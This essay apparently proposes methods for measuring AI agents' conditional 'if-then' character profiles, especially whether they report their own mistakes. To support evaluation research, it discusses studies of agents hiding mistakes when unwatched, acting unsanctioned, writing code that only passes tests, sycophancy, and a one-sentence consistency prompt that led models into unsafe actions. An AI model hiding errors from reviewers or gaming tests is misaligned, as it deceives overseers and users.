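The best case for saying that a conditional pattern can be good character is that nobody has time to help everyone, so a compassionate person has to put some people first. But this argument applies poorly to honesty. An agent that is truthful with its own user but lies to a supplier's agent could perhaps claim "honesty toward users". But telling the supplier's agent the truth, or declining to answer, would take hardly any extra effort, so limited time doesn't excuse the lie. Whether a limited pattern can be a virtue therefore depends on which virtue it is and why it is limited.

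Miller (2021), in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Character*, states such limits in a criterion for honesty. He proposes that honest people regularly refrain from cheating when they take part freely and the rules are fair, even if cheating is sure to benefit them. Someone could meet this criterion despite breaking the rules of a rigged game they were forced to play, but not if they regularly break fair rules because the prize is large. The criterion thus allows honest behavior to depend on whether participation is free and the rules are fair, but not on personal gain.

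### What developers want to keep constant

AI developers make a similar distinction. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, describing the character and conduct it wants from the model. It includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. But it wants Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting and to take on other voices when asked, like an actor who plays different parts but keeps the same values.

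OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, whose purpose it explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). According to LLMBase's summary, *OpenAI Model Spec Evolves into Comprehensive Framework for AI Behavior*, the behaviors it covers differ in what can change them. Neither users nor the companies that build on the model can override the hard rules. Truthfulness is a default that a user can change only by explicit instruction, such as asking the model to play a liar in a story. Tone and style can change without any instruction, because the model may infer from context what suits the conversation.

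These documents suggest listing, for each behavior, which conditions should be allowed to affect it and which should not. The table does this for some common cases.

| Behavior | May depend on | Should not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting its own mistakes | How serious the mistake is, whether the user already knows | Whether anyone will check, whether the report will cause annoyance |
| Tone | The task, the user's mood, a request for another voice | Whether a warmer tone would help hide bad news |
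| Acting without asking first | What the user has permitted, how easily the action can be undone | Whether anyone would notice |
| Helping with a bioweapons attack | Nothing | Any instruction, role or argument |

An agent's tone can vary more across situations than its honesty can, but it still has limits because an agent can use tone to mislead. Initiative also needs limits. In the AISI experiments, models told to act alone showed more unsanctioned behavior than models told to consult humans. An instruction to act alone is a good reason to ask fewer questions, but not to break rules.

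A test of how an agent behaves when observed should also specify who is watching and why. An agent helping an employee with a medical claim should say less when the employee's colleagues can read the screen, to protect the employee's privacy. An inspector grading the work, however, does not change what the employee needs to know about a mistake. A test that only compared "watched" with "unwatched" runs could therefore penalize an agent for being discreet.

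### Why a consistency score can mislead

If a researcher scored agents by how little their behavior varies, agents C and D would receive the same score, although one responds to the seriousness of a mistake and the other to the presence of a witness. An agent that never reported any mistake would get a perfect score, and so would an agent that interrupted its user over every misspelling.

Measuring variation separately for each condition makes more sense. Agent C's reporting rate is the same in supervised and unattended runs, but 75 points lower for trivial mistakes than for serious ones. Agent D's rate is the same for serious and trivial mistakes, but 75 points lower in unattended runs than in supervised ones. The drop is a fault in agent D and a merit in agent C, at least if we agree that trivial mistakes are not worth reporting. For tone, a lack of variation might be a fault, as when an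 agent uses the same cheerful voice for a birthday invitation and a letter of condolence.

Scores for following a set of rules avoid part of the problem, because they compare behavior with a standard. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with the Model Spec and reported overall rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. A later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%. Such scores reward a model for varying its behavior when the rules call for it. But the standard covers tone and personality as well as honesty, so a model that was often too chatty could score the same 87% as one that sometimes deceived people. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the failures are spread over all situations or concentrated in one. A model that failed only in the 13% of cases where it thought no one was watching would be far more worrying than one whose failures were scattered.

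The same question applies to Claude's sycophancy rates, which were much higher in conversations about spirituality than overall. A gentler tone is often appropriate when someone talks about their faith, but telling them what they want to hear about a plan to give away their savings is not. A researcher can't interpret the higher rate without knowing which of these behaviors the measure picked up.

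### Who decides which conditions may matter

Every entry in such a list is a moral judgment, and people disagree about many of them. Miller points out that data can show how often people tell the truth, but not whether they should tell it in a given case. The classic example is a murderer, or a Nazi, who comes to the door and asks where someone is hiding. If an agent lies only in that situation, one philosopher will record a lapse and another good judgment.

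More ordinary cases are also open to dispute. A patient may ask an agent not to mention survival rates. A company may instruct its agent not to volunteer that a competitor is cheaper. Some people would let the agent follow both instructions, while others would let it follow only the patient's. The reviewer of Miller's book finds even Maria a hard case if she adopts a crude political ideology and feels nothing about the misfortunes of her wealthy neighbors. She may then be compassionate only as a social worker, mother and friend, but the reviewer is not sure.

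A developer that sells an agent to other businesses also has a commercial reason to treat business instructions as permitted conditions when it writes the list. If it tests the agent against its own list, a high score shows that the agent does what the developer wants, which may or may not be good.

This objection is correct, but it does not make all lists equally good. One rough check is whether the agent could tell the affected person about the condition without defeating its purpose. "I write more briefly when you are in a hurry" passes. "I tell you about my mistakes only when you would find out anyway" does not, because a user who knew this would start checking everything. The check can fail a harmless pattern or pass a bad one. An agent planning a surprise party does nothing wrong by keeping it secret, and an agent that announces it will flatter anyone who pays does not become honest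 by saying so.

Researchers can also publish their list before they run the tests, then report the results for each condition. Readers who disagree with an entry can then score the same runs by their own list. If agent C beats agent D on both lists, the disagreement doesn't affect which one they should choose. If the ranking changes, they know which moral judgment the choice depends on.

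## How to measure an agent's if-then profile and test the three views

Reporting an agent's results separately for each condition is useful only if the differences between conditions would recur on new tasks. Researchers have begun to measure how consistently AI agents behave, but most of this research covers working habits, such as how often an agent edits files or which tools it calls, and little of it covers conduct such as admitting mistakes.

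### What existing consistency scores measure

In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) introduced a score called the Behavioral Consistency Metric. They analyzed 9,191 runs in which six systems tried to fix software problems. For each run, they calculated 12 features, including how many steps the agent took, how often it hit errors and what share of its steps it spent editing files. They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether a run succeeded, then listed how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each run. A system's score is the average similarity between the lists for pairs of its runs. It is 1 if all the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

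| System | All runs, mostly on different tasks | Repeats of the same task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 | 38% |
| Llama-405B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Llama-70B | 0.07 | 0.31 | 17% |
| Llama-8B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 15% |

The sixth system, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 over all its runs, but only four of its tasks had enough repeats to compare. Taken at face value, the table shows that the Llama agents had some temporal stability and almost no consistency from task to task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high levels of both.

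The gap between Claude and Llama is hard to take at face value because it depends on the step that converts features into pushes on the classifier's prediction. When Banerjee and Raichura put the 12 features on a common scale and compared them directly, the gap disappeared and all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54. Suppose the classifier has learned that runs of under 40 steps tend to succeed. It will push the prediction up for a run of 38 steps and down for one of 42, although the two are nearly the same length. It will push the prediction up for runs of both 10 and 30 steps, although they differ much more. A system whose runs fall near such a dividing line can therefore score low without being erratic.

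The Llama agents also all used the same scaffold, SWE-agent, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the models from those of the scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs were less alike on repeats of one task than across all tasks. That is odd for a measure of consistency, though the repeats came from only 60 tasks. The systems date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

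Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used a simpler method. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, 1,140 runs in all, using simulated tools such as a calendar and an email program. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the additions, removals and replacements of tool calls needed to turn one sequence into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.87, so agents usually called the same tools in the same order. The details they gave the tools, such as search phrases and the wording of messages, had an average similarity of only 0.69, but variation in these details had no detectable relationship with success.

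One result may reflect a person-by-situation interaction. On vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", Llama 3.3 70B's sequences had a similarity of only 0.54, while the models from OpenAI and Anthropic stayed above 0.80. But the study used only four vague tasks, and Yagubyan recommends at least ten per category. Ten runs per task were also too few for precise scores, since scores from one half of the runs correlated at 0.66 with those from the other half.

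Both studies measure how similar an agent's runs are to each other, so neither yields an if-then profile of character. Such a profile would compare the agent's behavior in each kind of situation with that of other agents. Also, whether an agent calls the calendar before the email program doesn't reflect its character.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closer in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, which looked for traits in 27,803 published agent runs from 80 models. They measured 318 features of what agents did and how they wrote, and subtracted the average effects of the task and the scaffold. For 179 features, a model's average on half of its runs at a task matched its average on the other half. Of those, 118 also ranked the models similarly from task to task, and 79 of these clearly distinguished one model from another. The researchers derived six traits from these 79, such as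 how often a model states a plan before acting.

This supports the trait view, although a feature needed an average correlation between tasks of only 0.3 to be accepted. Zhao and colleagues were looking for traits, so they discarded the 61 features that were stable within tasks but ranked models differently from one task to another. An if-then profile would produce that pattern, but scaffolds could too, because subtracting a scaffold's average effect does not remove the ways in which it suits one model better than another.

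### A procedure for measuring profiles

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of AI agents should examine how agents act as well as whether they succeed. One coding agent might fix a bug properly while another writes code that works only for the cases in the tests, and both would pass. In their terms, a score M does not identify a property φ if two agents can have the same M and different φ. A behavioral test adds a measurement that differs whenever φ does. For example, agents A and B in the first section have the same average, but measuring their rates separately for supervised and unattended runs distinguishes them.

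Cherep and colleagues also propose testing agents in settings that look different but present the same underlying choice, such as taking a risk when shopping and when investing. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* had already proposed applying Mischel and Shoda's if-then framework to language models by designing situational cues. These ideas suggest the following procedure:

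1. Choose a behavior that researchers can score in the same way everywhere.
2. Choose a few features of situations that may affect it, and define each situation class as a combination of those features.
3. Build several tasks for each class that look different on the surface.
4. Run every agent several times on every task.
5. Subtract each situation's average and each agent's average.
6. Split the tasks into two sets and correlate the profiles from one set with those from the other.
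7. Estimate how much of the variation is interaction and how much is noise.

The behavior has to be possible in every task. An agent can't report a mistake it never made, so researchers could plant one, for example by having a tool return a wrong figure and later reveal the error. They should also check that the agent noticed the error, or they will confuse inattention with dishonesty. They also need tasks on which agents differ. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models from different developers recommended the same action more than 83% of the time, even in dilemmas that divided people evenly. Once researchers subtract each situation's average from such data, there may be little variation left to measure.

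The AISI experiments are the best existing example of how to vary features independently, but Järviniemi and colleagues describe how such comparisons can mislead. If researchers rework a task that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, misbehavior may drop only because they stopped reworking the task after an unusually bad set of runs. A feature can also affect behavior by making an agent suspect a test. In the Claude 4.5 models, conflicts and threats raised the odds of voicing this suspicion, but at most about doubled them.

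A class needs several tasks because researchers can be wrong about which situations belong together. Järviniemi and colleagues considered two of their workplace scenarios, one about buying chips and one about choosing messages for a chief executive, quite similar in theme and structure, but strategic features such as goals and threats explained very different shares of the models' behavior in the two. If an agent's behavior on one task predicts its behavior on other tasks in the class no better than on tasks outside it, the researcher's grouping doesn't reflect a pattern in the agent's behavior.

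Rewording a task does not replace building a new one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink as researchers add items, wordings and repeats from errors due to fixed choices, such as the scoring method. If one language model scores all the runs and counts apologies as admissions, more runs will not remove the error. All wordings of a task must also measure the same thing, so a version that adds "be completely honest" belongs in another class.

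Repeated runs are necessary because one run per task can't separate a stable response to that task from chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 sets of agent tests that rarely repeated the same combination of model, scaffold and task, so it couldn't separate the response specific to each combination from noise. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) did repeat its runs and attributed only about 1% of the variation to repeats, but that figure seems to cover only shifts that affect a whole repeat. Chance variation on single questions would fall in the quarter of the variation that the study left unexplained.

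Researchers also have to decide whether to vary the scaffold, which depends on what they count as the person. On nine of the benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues could rank combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84, and only testing with more scaffolds would have helped much, since even infinitely many tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. By contrast, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that in scientific tasks the model accounted for about 45% of the explained variation, and the scaffold and tool descriptions together for less than 2%. Both studies measured success, so nobody knows which result is closer to the truth for honesty. A study that makes claims about a model's weights should use at least two or three scaffolds.

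### A worked example

Suppose researchers test twelve agents on whether they tell the user about a mistake. They vary three features: whether a person will review the work, whether reporting the mistake would make the agent miss a deadline, and whether the user has just criticized the agent. The combinations of these features make eight situation classes. The researchers build ten tasks for each class and run every agent ten times on each task, which takes 800 runs per agent. They then split the tasks in each class into two sets of five, with 50 runs per agent in each set.

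The table shows invented results for one of them, agent E. Each rate is the percentage of runs in which an agent reported its mistake.

| Situation class | Set 1: all agents | Set 1: agent E | Set 1: profile | Set 2: all agents | Set 2: agent E | Set 2: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 84 | 90 | +8 | 82 | 94 | +14 |
| Reviewed, criticized | 80 | 66 | −12 | 80 | 80 | +2 |
| Reviewed, deadline | 72 | 88 | +18 | 70 | 68 | 0 |
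| Reviewed, deadline, criticized | 68 | 56 | −10 | 66 | 46 | −18 |
| Unreviewed | 70 | 82 | +14 | 72 | 78 | +8 |
| Unreviewed, criticized | 66 | 48 | −16 | 64 | 56 | −6 |
| Unreviewed, deadline | 54 | 54 | +2 | 56 | 66 | +12 |
| Unreviewed, deadline, criticized | 50 | 44 | −4 | 54 | 40 | −12 |
| Average | 68 | 66 | 0 | 68 | 66 | 0 |

Agent E's elevation is 2 points below the average agent's in both sets. To get E's profile, the researchers subtract each situation's average from E's rate and add back those 2 points. In the first row, that gives 90 − 84 + 2 = 8.

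Chance alone can produce several of these figures. If an agent's true rate is 50%, the standard error of its observed rate over n runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about 7 percentage points for 50 runs and 2.5 for 400. A profile figure of +2 or −4 therefore can't be distinguished from zero here.

The profiles from the two sets correlate at 0.55. As with the camp children, one individual's correlation is weak evidence, because with eight classes, random profiles would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in six. With only two classes, such as supervised and unattended runs, every correlation is exactly 1 or −1. If the correlations of all twelve agents averaged 0.55, chance would be a very poor explanation, because the average of twelve random correlations would have a standard error of only about 0.11.

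The researchers can also use the two sets to separate interaction from noise. They multiply each profile figure in set 1 by the matching figure in set 2, add the products and divide by 7, one less than the number of classes. The result is 548 / 7, or about 78. It estimates the variance of agent E's stable profile, because the sets share no tasks or runs and so their noise is unrelated. The square root, about 9 points, is the typical size of E's stable departures from what its averages would predict. The total variance of the profile figures averages 144 over the two sets, so about 66 of that is noise.

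Chance variation over 50 runs should account for about 39 of those 66. The other 27 presumably reflects differences between tasks in the same class, and repeating the same tasks would not reduce it. With a larger budget, the researchers could run each existing task 80 times, for 400 runs per class in each set, which would raise the expected correlation between the profiles from 0.55 to about 0.71. If they instead built eight times as many tasks and ran each ten times, the correlation would rise to about 0.90. The Spearman-Brown formula gives only the second figure, because it assumes that the added observations average out every kind of noise.

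Grouping the classes by feature shows E's pattern more clearly than the correlation does. In set 1, criticism lowered E's rate by 25 points on average, compared with 4 for the average agent. In set 2, it lowered E's rate by 21 points and the average agent's again by 4. E's rate therefore dropped by 21 points more than the average agent's in set 1 and 17 more in set 2, each with a standard error of about 6. Three features and twelve agents gave the researchers 36 chances to find a striking difference in set 1, but this one is believable because it appeared again in set 2.

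### Which agents to compare with

A profile depends on the other agents in the comparison. If researchers compare three agents and replace one that reports 30% of its mistakes in one class of situations with one that reports 90%, the average for that class rises by 20 points. The other two then look much less candid in that class, although neither has changed.

Choosing one model from each developer does not solve this. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured misconduct in the emails of agents doing business with one another, and found rates from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. The standard deviation between versions in the same family averaged about 10 percentage points, while the standard deviation between family averages was about 2. Part of this gap arises because averages vary less than the individual models that go into them. Even so,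 using a different version from the same developer could noticeably change the comparison.

Standard scores, which the camp researchers used, make the problem worse when there are few agents. They divide by the standard deviation in each situation, which three agents estimate very poorly. If agents' rates follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With twelve agents, the range is about 0.7 to 1.7 times. In a strong situation where nearly every agent reports its mistakes, the standard deviation is tiny, so one or two unusual runs can produce an extreme score. With a small group, it is safer to leave the profile in percentage points and publish the list of agents so that others can recalculate it with a different group.

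### Predicting behavior on unseen tasks

A correlation between profiles shows that a pattern recurs, but not how much it helps with prediction. The deciding test is whether knowledge of an agent's responses to features improves predictions on tasks that nobody used to measure those responses. Researchers would first fit a model with only the averages:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + a

Here p is the chance that the agent reports its mistake, s depends on the situation class and a on the agent. They would then add the agent's own response to each feature:

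log(p / (1 − p)) = s + a + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and each c is how much more or less than usual this agent responds to that feature. The left side uses odds because percentages can create false interactions. Suppose a candid agent's log-odds are 1 higher than other agents' in every situation. Its rate will be 73% where theirs is 50%, and 98% where theirs is 95%. Because the gap is 23 percentage points in one situation and 3 in the other, the agent would appear to respond to the situation differently from the others if we compared percentages.

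The researchers can run a rough version of the test in percentage points by using agent E's results on set 1 to predict its results on set 2.

| Basis for the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Agent and situation averages | 11.0 points |
| Those averages and E's responses to the three features | 8.5 points |
| E's full profile over the eight classes, taken at face value | 10.9 points |

The responses to features improve on the averages, but the full profile barely does because it copies the noise in all eight classes. A researcher who tried only the full profile might wrongly conclude that E had no useful if-then pattern.

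The three views differ in what should improve predictions.

| View | Situation averages | Agent averages | Agents' own responses to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | May help | Help a lot | Add nothing |
| Situation | Help a lot | Add little | Add little |
| If-then | May help | May help | Improve predictions on unseen tasks |

The trait theorist can reply that some situations bring out the same tendency more than other situations do. Researchers can test this by multiplying each agent's average by a number that depends on the class. If that predicts behavior as well as fitting each agent's separate responses to features, the agents differ in the strength of one trait and individual profiles are unnecessary. The situationist can reply that if the twelve agents all come from similar training, they may differ little now, and a more varied group could still reveal large differences.

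A harder test would be to leave out a whole class, such as unreviewed work with a deadline and recent criticism, and predict it from the other seven. This checks whether responses to features combine in a regular way. Järviniemi and colleagues assumed that they do, checked only briefly for combined effects, and found nothing significant. They have published their code and transcripts, so anyone could try the prediction test on their data by leaving out one workplace at a time. With only 11 workplaces, several of them variants of the same scenario, the result would be suggestive at best.

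The closest existing results are mixed. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely each of 100 models would have been to choose each action in 500 recorded runs in a simulated household. They then predicted each model's success on new household tasks from the results of the other 99. A model's average likelihood of choosing the recorded actions predicted its success poorly (correlation 0.20). Its size was a better predictor (0.63), and the pattern of which actions it favored in which states was the best of the three (0.88).

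The shape of a model's preferences therefore predicted success far better than their level did. But the level here measures how closely a model's choices match the recorded ones, not a trait like honesty, and the researchers predicted success, not conduct. The shape also predicted less well on a set of web tasks, where the same method reached 0.28 and size reached 0.64.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging for trait theorists. It predicts models' decisions from their other answers, including decisions in a subject area left out when fitting the method. For more capable models, accurate prediction required less information about the particular setting. If the same is true of conduct, broad scores may become more useful as models improve.

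These tests can't guarantee how an agent will act when a situation has an important feature that the researchers never varied. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes this precise for agents that choose what they believe is best. It calls an agent weakly predictable in a changed environment if past behavior and some assumptions about the agent's beliefs rule out at least one choice, and strongly predictable if they rule out all but one. An agent whose profile has been stable over thousands of office tasks may not be even weakly predictable when it first gets the power to delete backups.

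### When conduct changes during a long task

Suppose an agent reliably reports its mistakes for the first two hours of a long task and then stops reporting them. Its profile may be the same and its situation may have changed, for example because the person reviewing its work has logged off. Or its profile may have changed, so that it would now hide mistakes even with a reviewer present. The record of the run looks the same in both cases.

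Researchers can tell them apart by bringing back the earlier kind of situation. They could have the reviewer return and give the agent new tasks of the same class as the first ones. The following rates are invented.

| Invented example | Early, reviewed | Middle, unreviewed | Late, reviewed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable profile | 90% | 40% | 88% |
| Changed profile | 90% | 40% | 45% |

With 50 runs in each period, this test could easily distinguish 88% from 45%. It would not reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%, because the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. The researchers would also need a comparison group that works for just as long with a reviewer present throughout. If reporting also falls in that group, the cause is probably the length of the task rather than the reviewer's absence.

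The test requires that the earlier situation has actually returned. After two hours, the agent's context still contains everything that happened in between, perhaps including a remark from the user that nobody reads the reports. If the rate of candor stays low, researchers can clear the conversation, delete the agent's notes and try again. If candor then returns, the change was in the text the agent had carried over. Whether to call that a changed agent or a changed situation depends on whether memory counts as part of the agent.

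*History Anchors* (2026) shows how strongly a record of earlier actions can interact with an instruction. The study gave models 100 scenarios in which the record already contained three harmful steps. With an ordinary prompt, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe action next. When the researchers added one sentence asking the models to stay consistent with their earlier behavior, the models chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The weights were the same throughout, so someone who saw only the second set of results could easily mistake a response to an instruction for a lasting change of character. The researchers did not remove the sentence partway through a run, so the study does not show whether the models would then have gone back to choosing safe actions.

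Vaid's networks of coding agents come closer to a return test. All the agents followed the rules on their second problem, so the first problem probably didn't make them cheat in a general and lasting way. But the second problem was different from the first. Vaid would have had to give the agents another problem like the first, without a cheating neighbor, to find out whether their response to the original situation had changed.

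Return tests are much easier to run on AI agents than on people, because researchers can save an agent's state after two hours and start many copies from that point. They can then bring the reviewer back for some copies and let the others continue alone. But the copies share one history, so 50 of them show how the agent behaves after that history, not after long tasks in general. For the same 50 runs, ten separate histories with five copies each would give a better estimate of the agent's general behavior after long tasks. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) points out that copies that talk to one another are not independent either, and recommends comparing them with copies that had no contact. The paper leaves open whether the drift caused by such contact persists.
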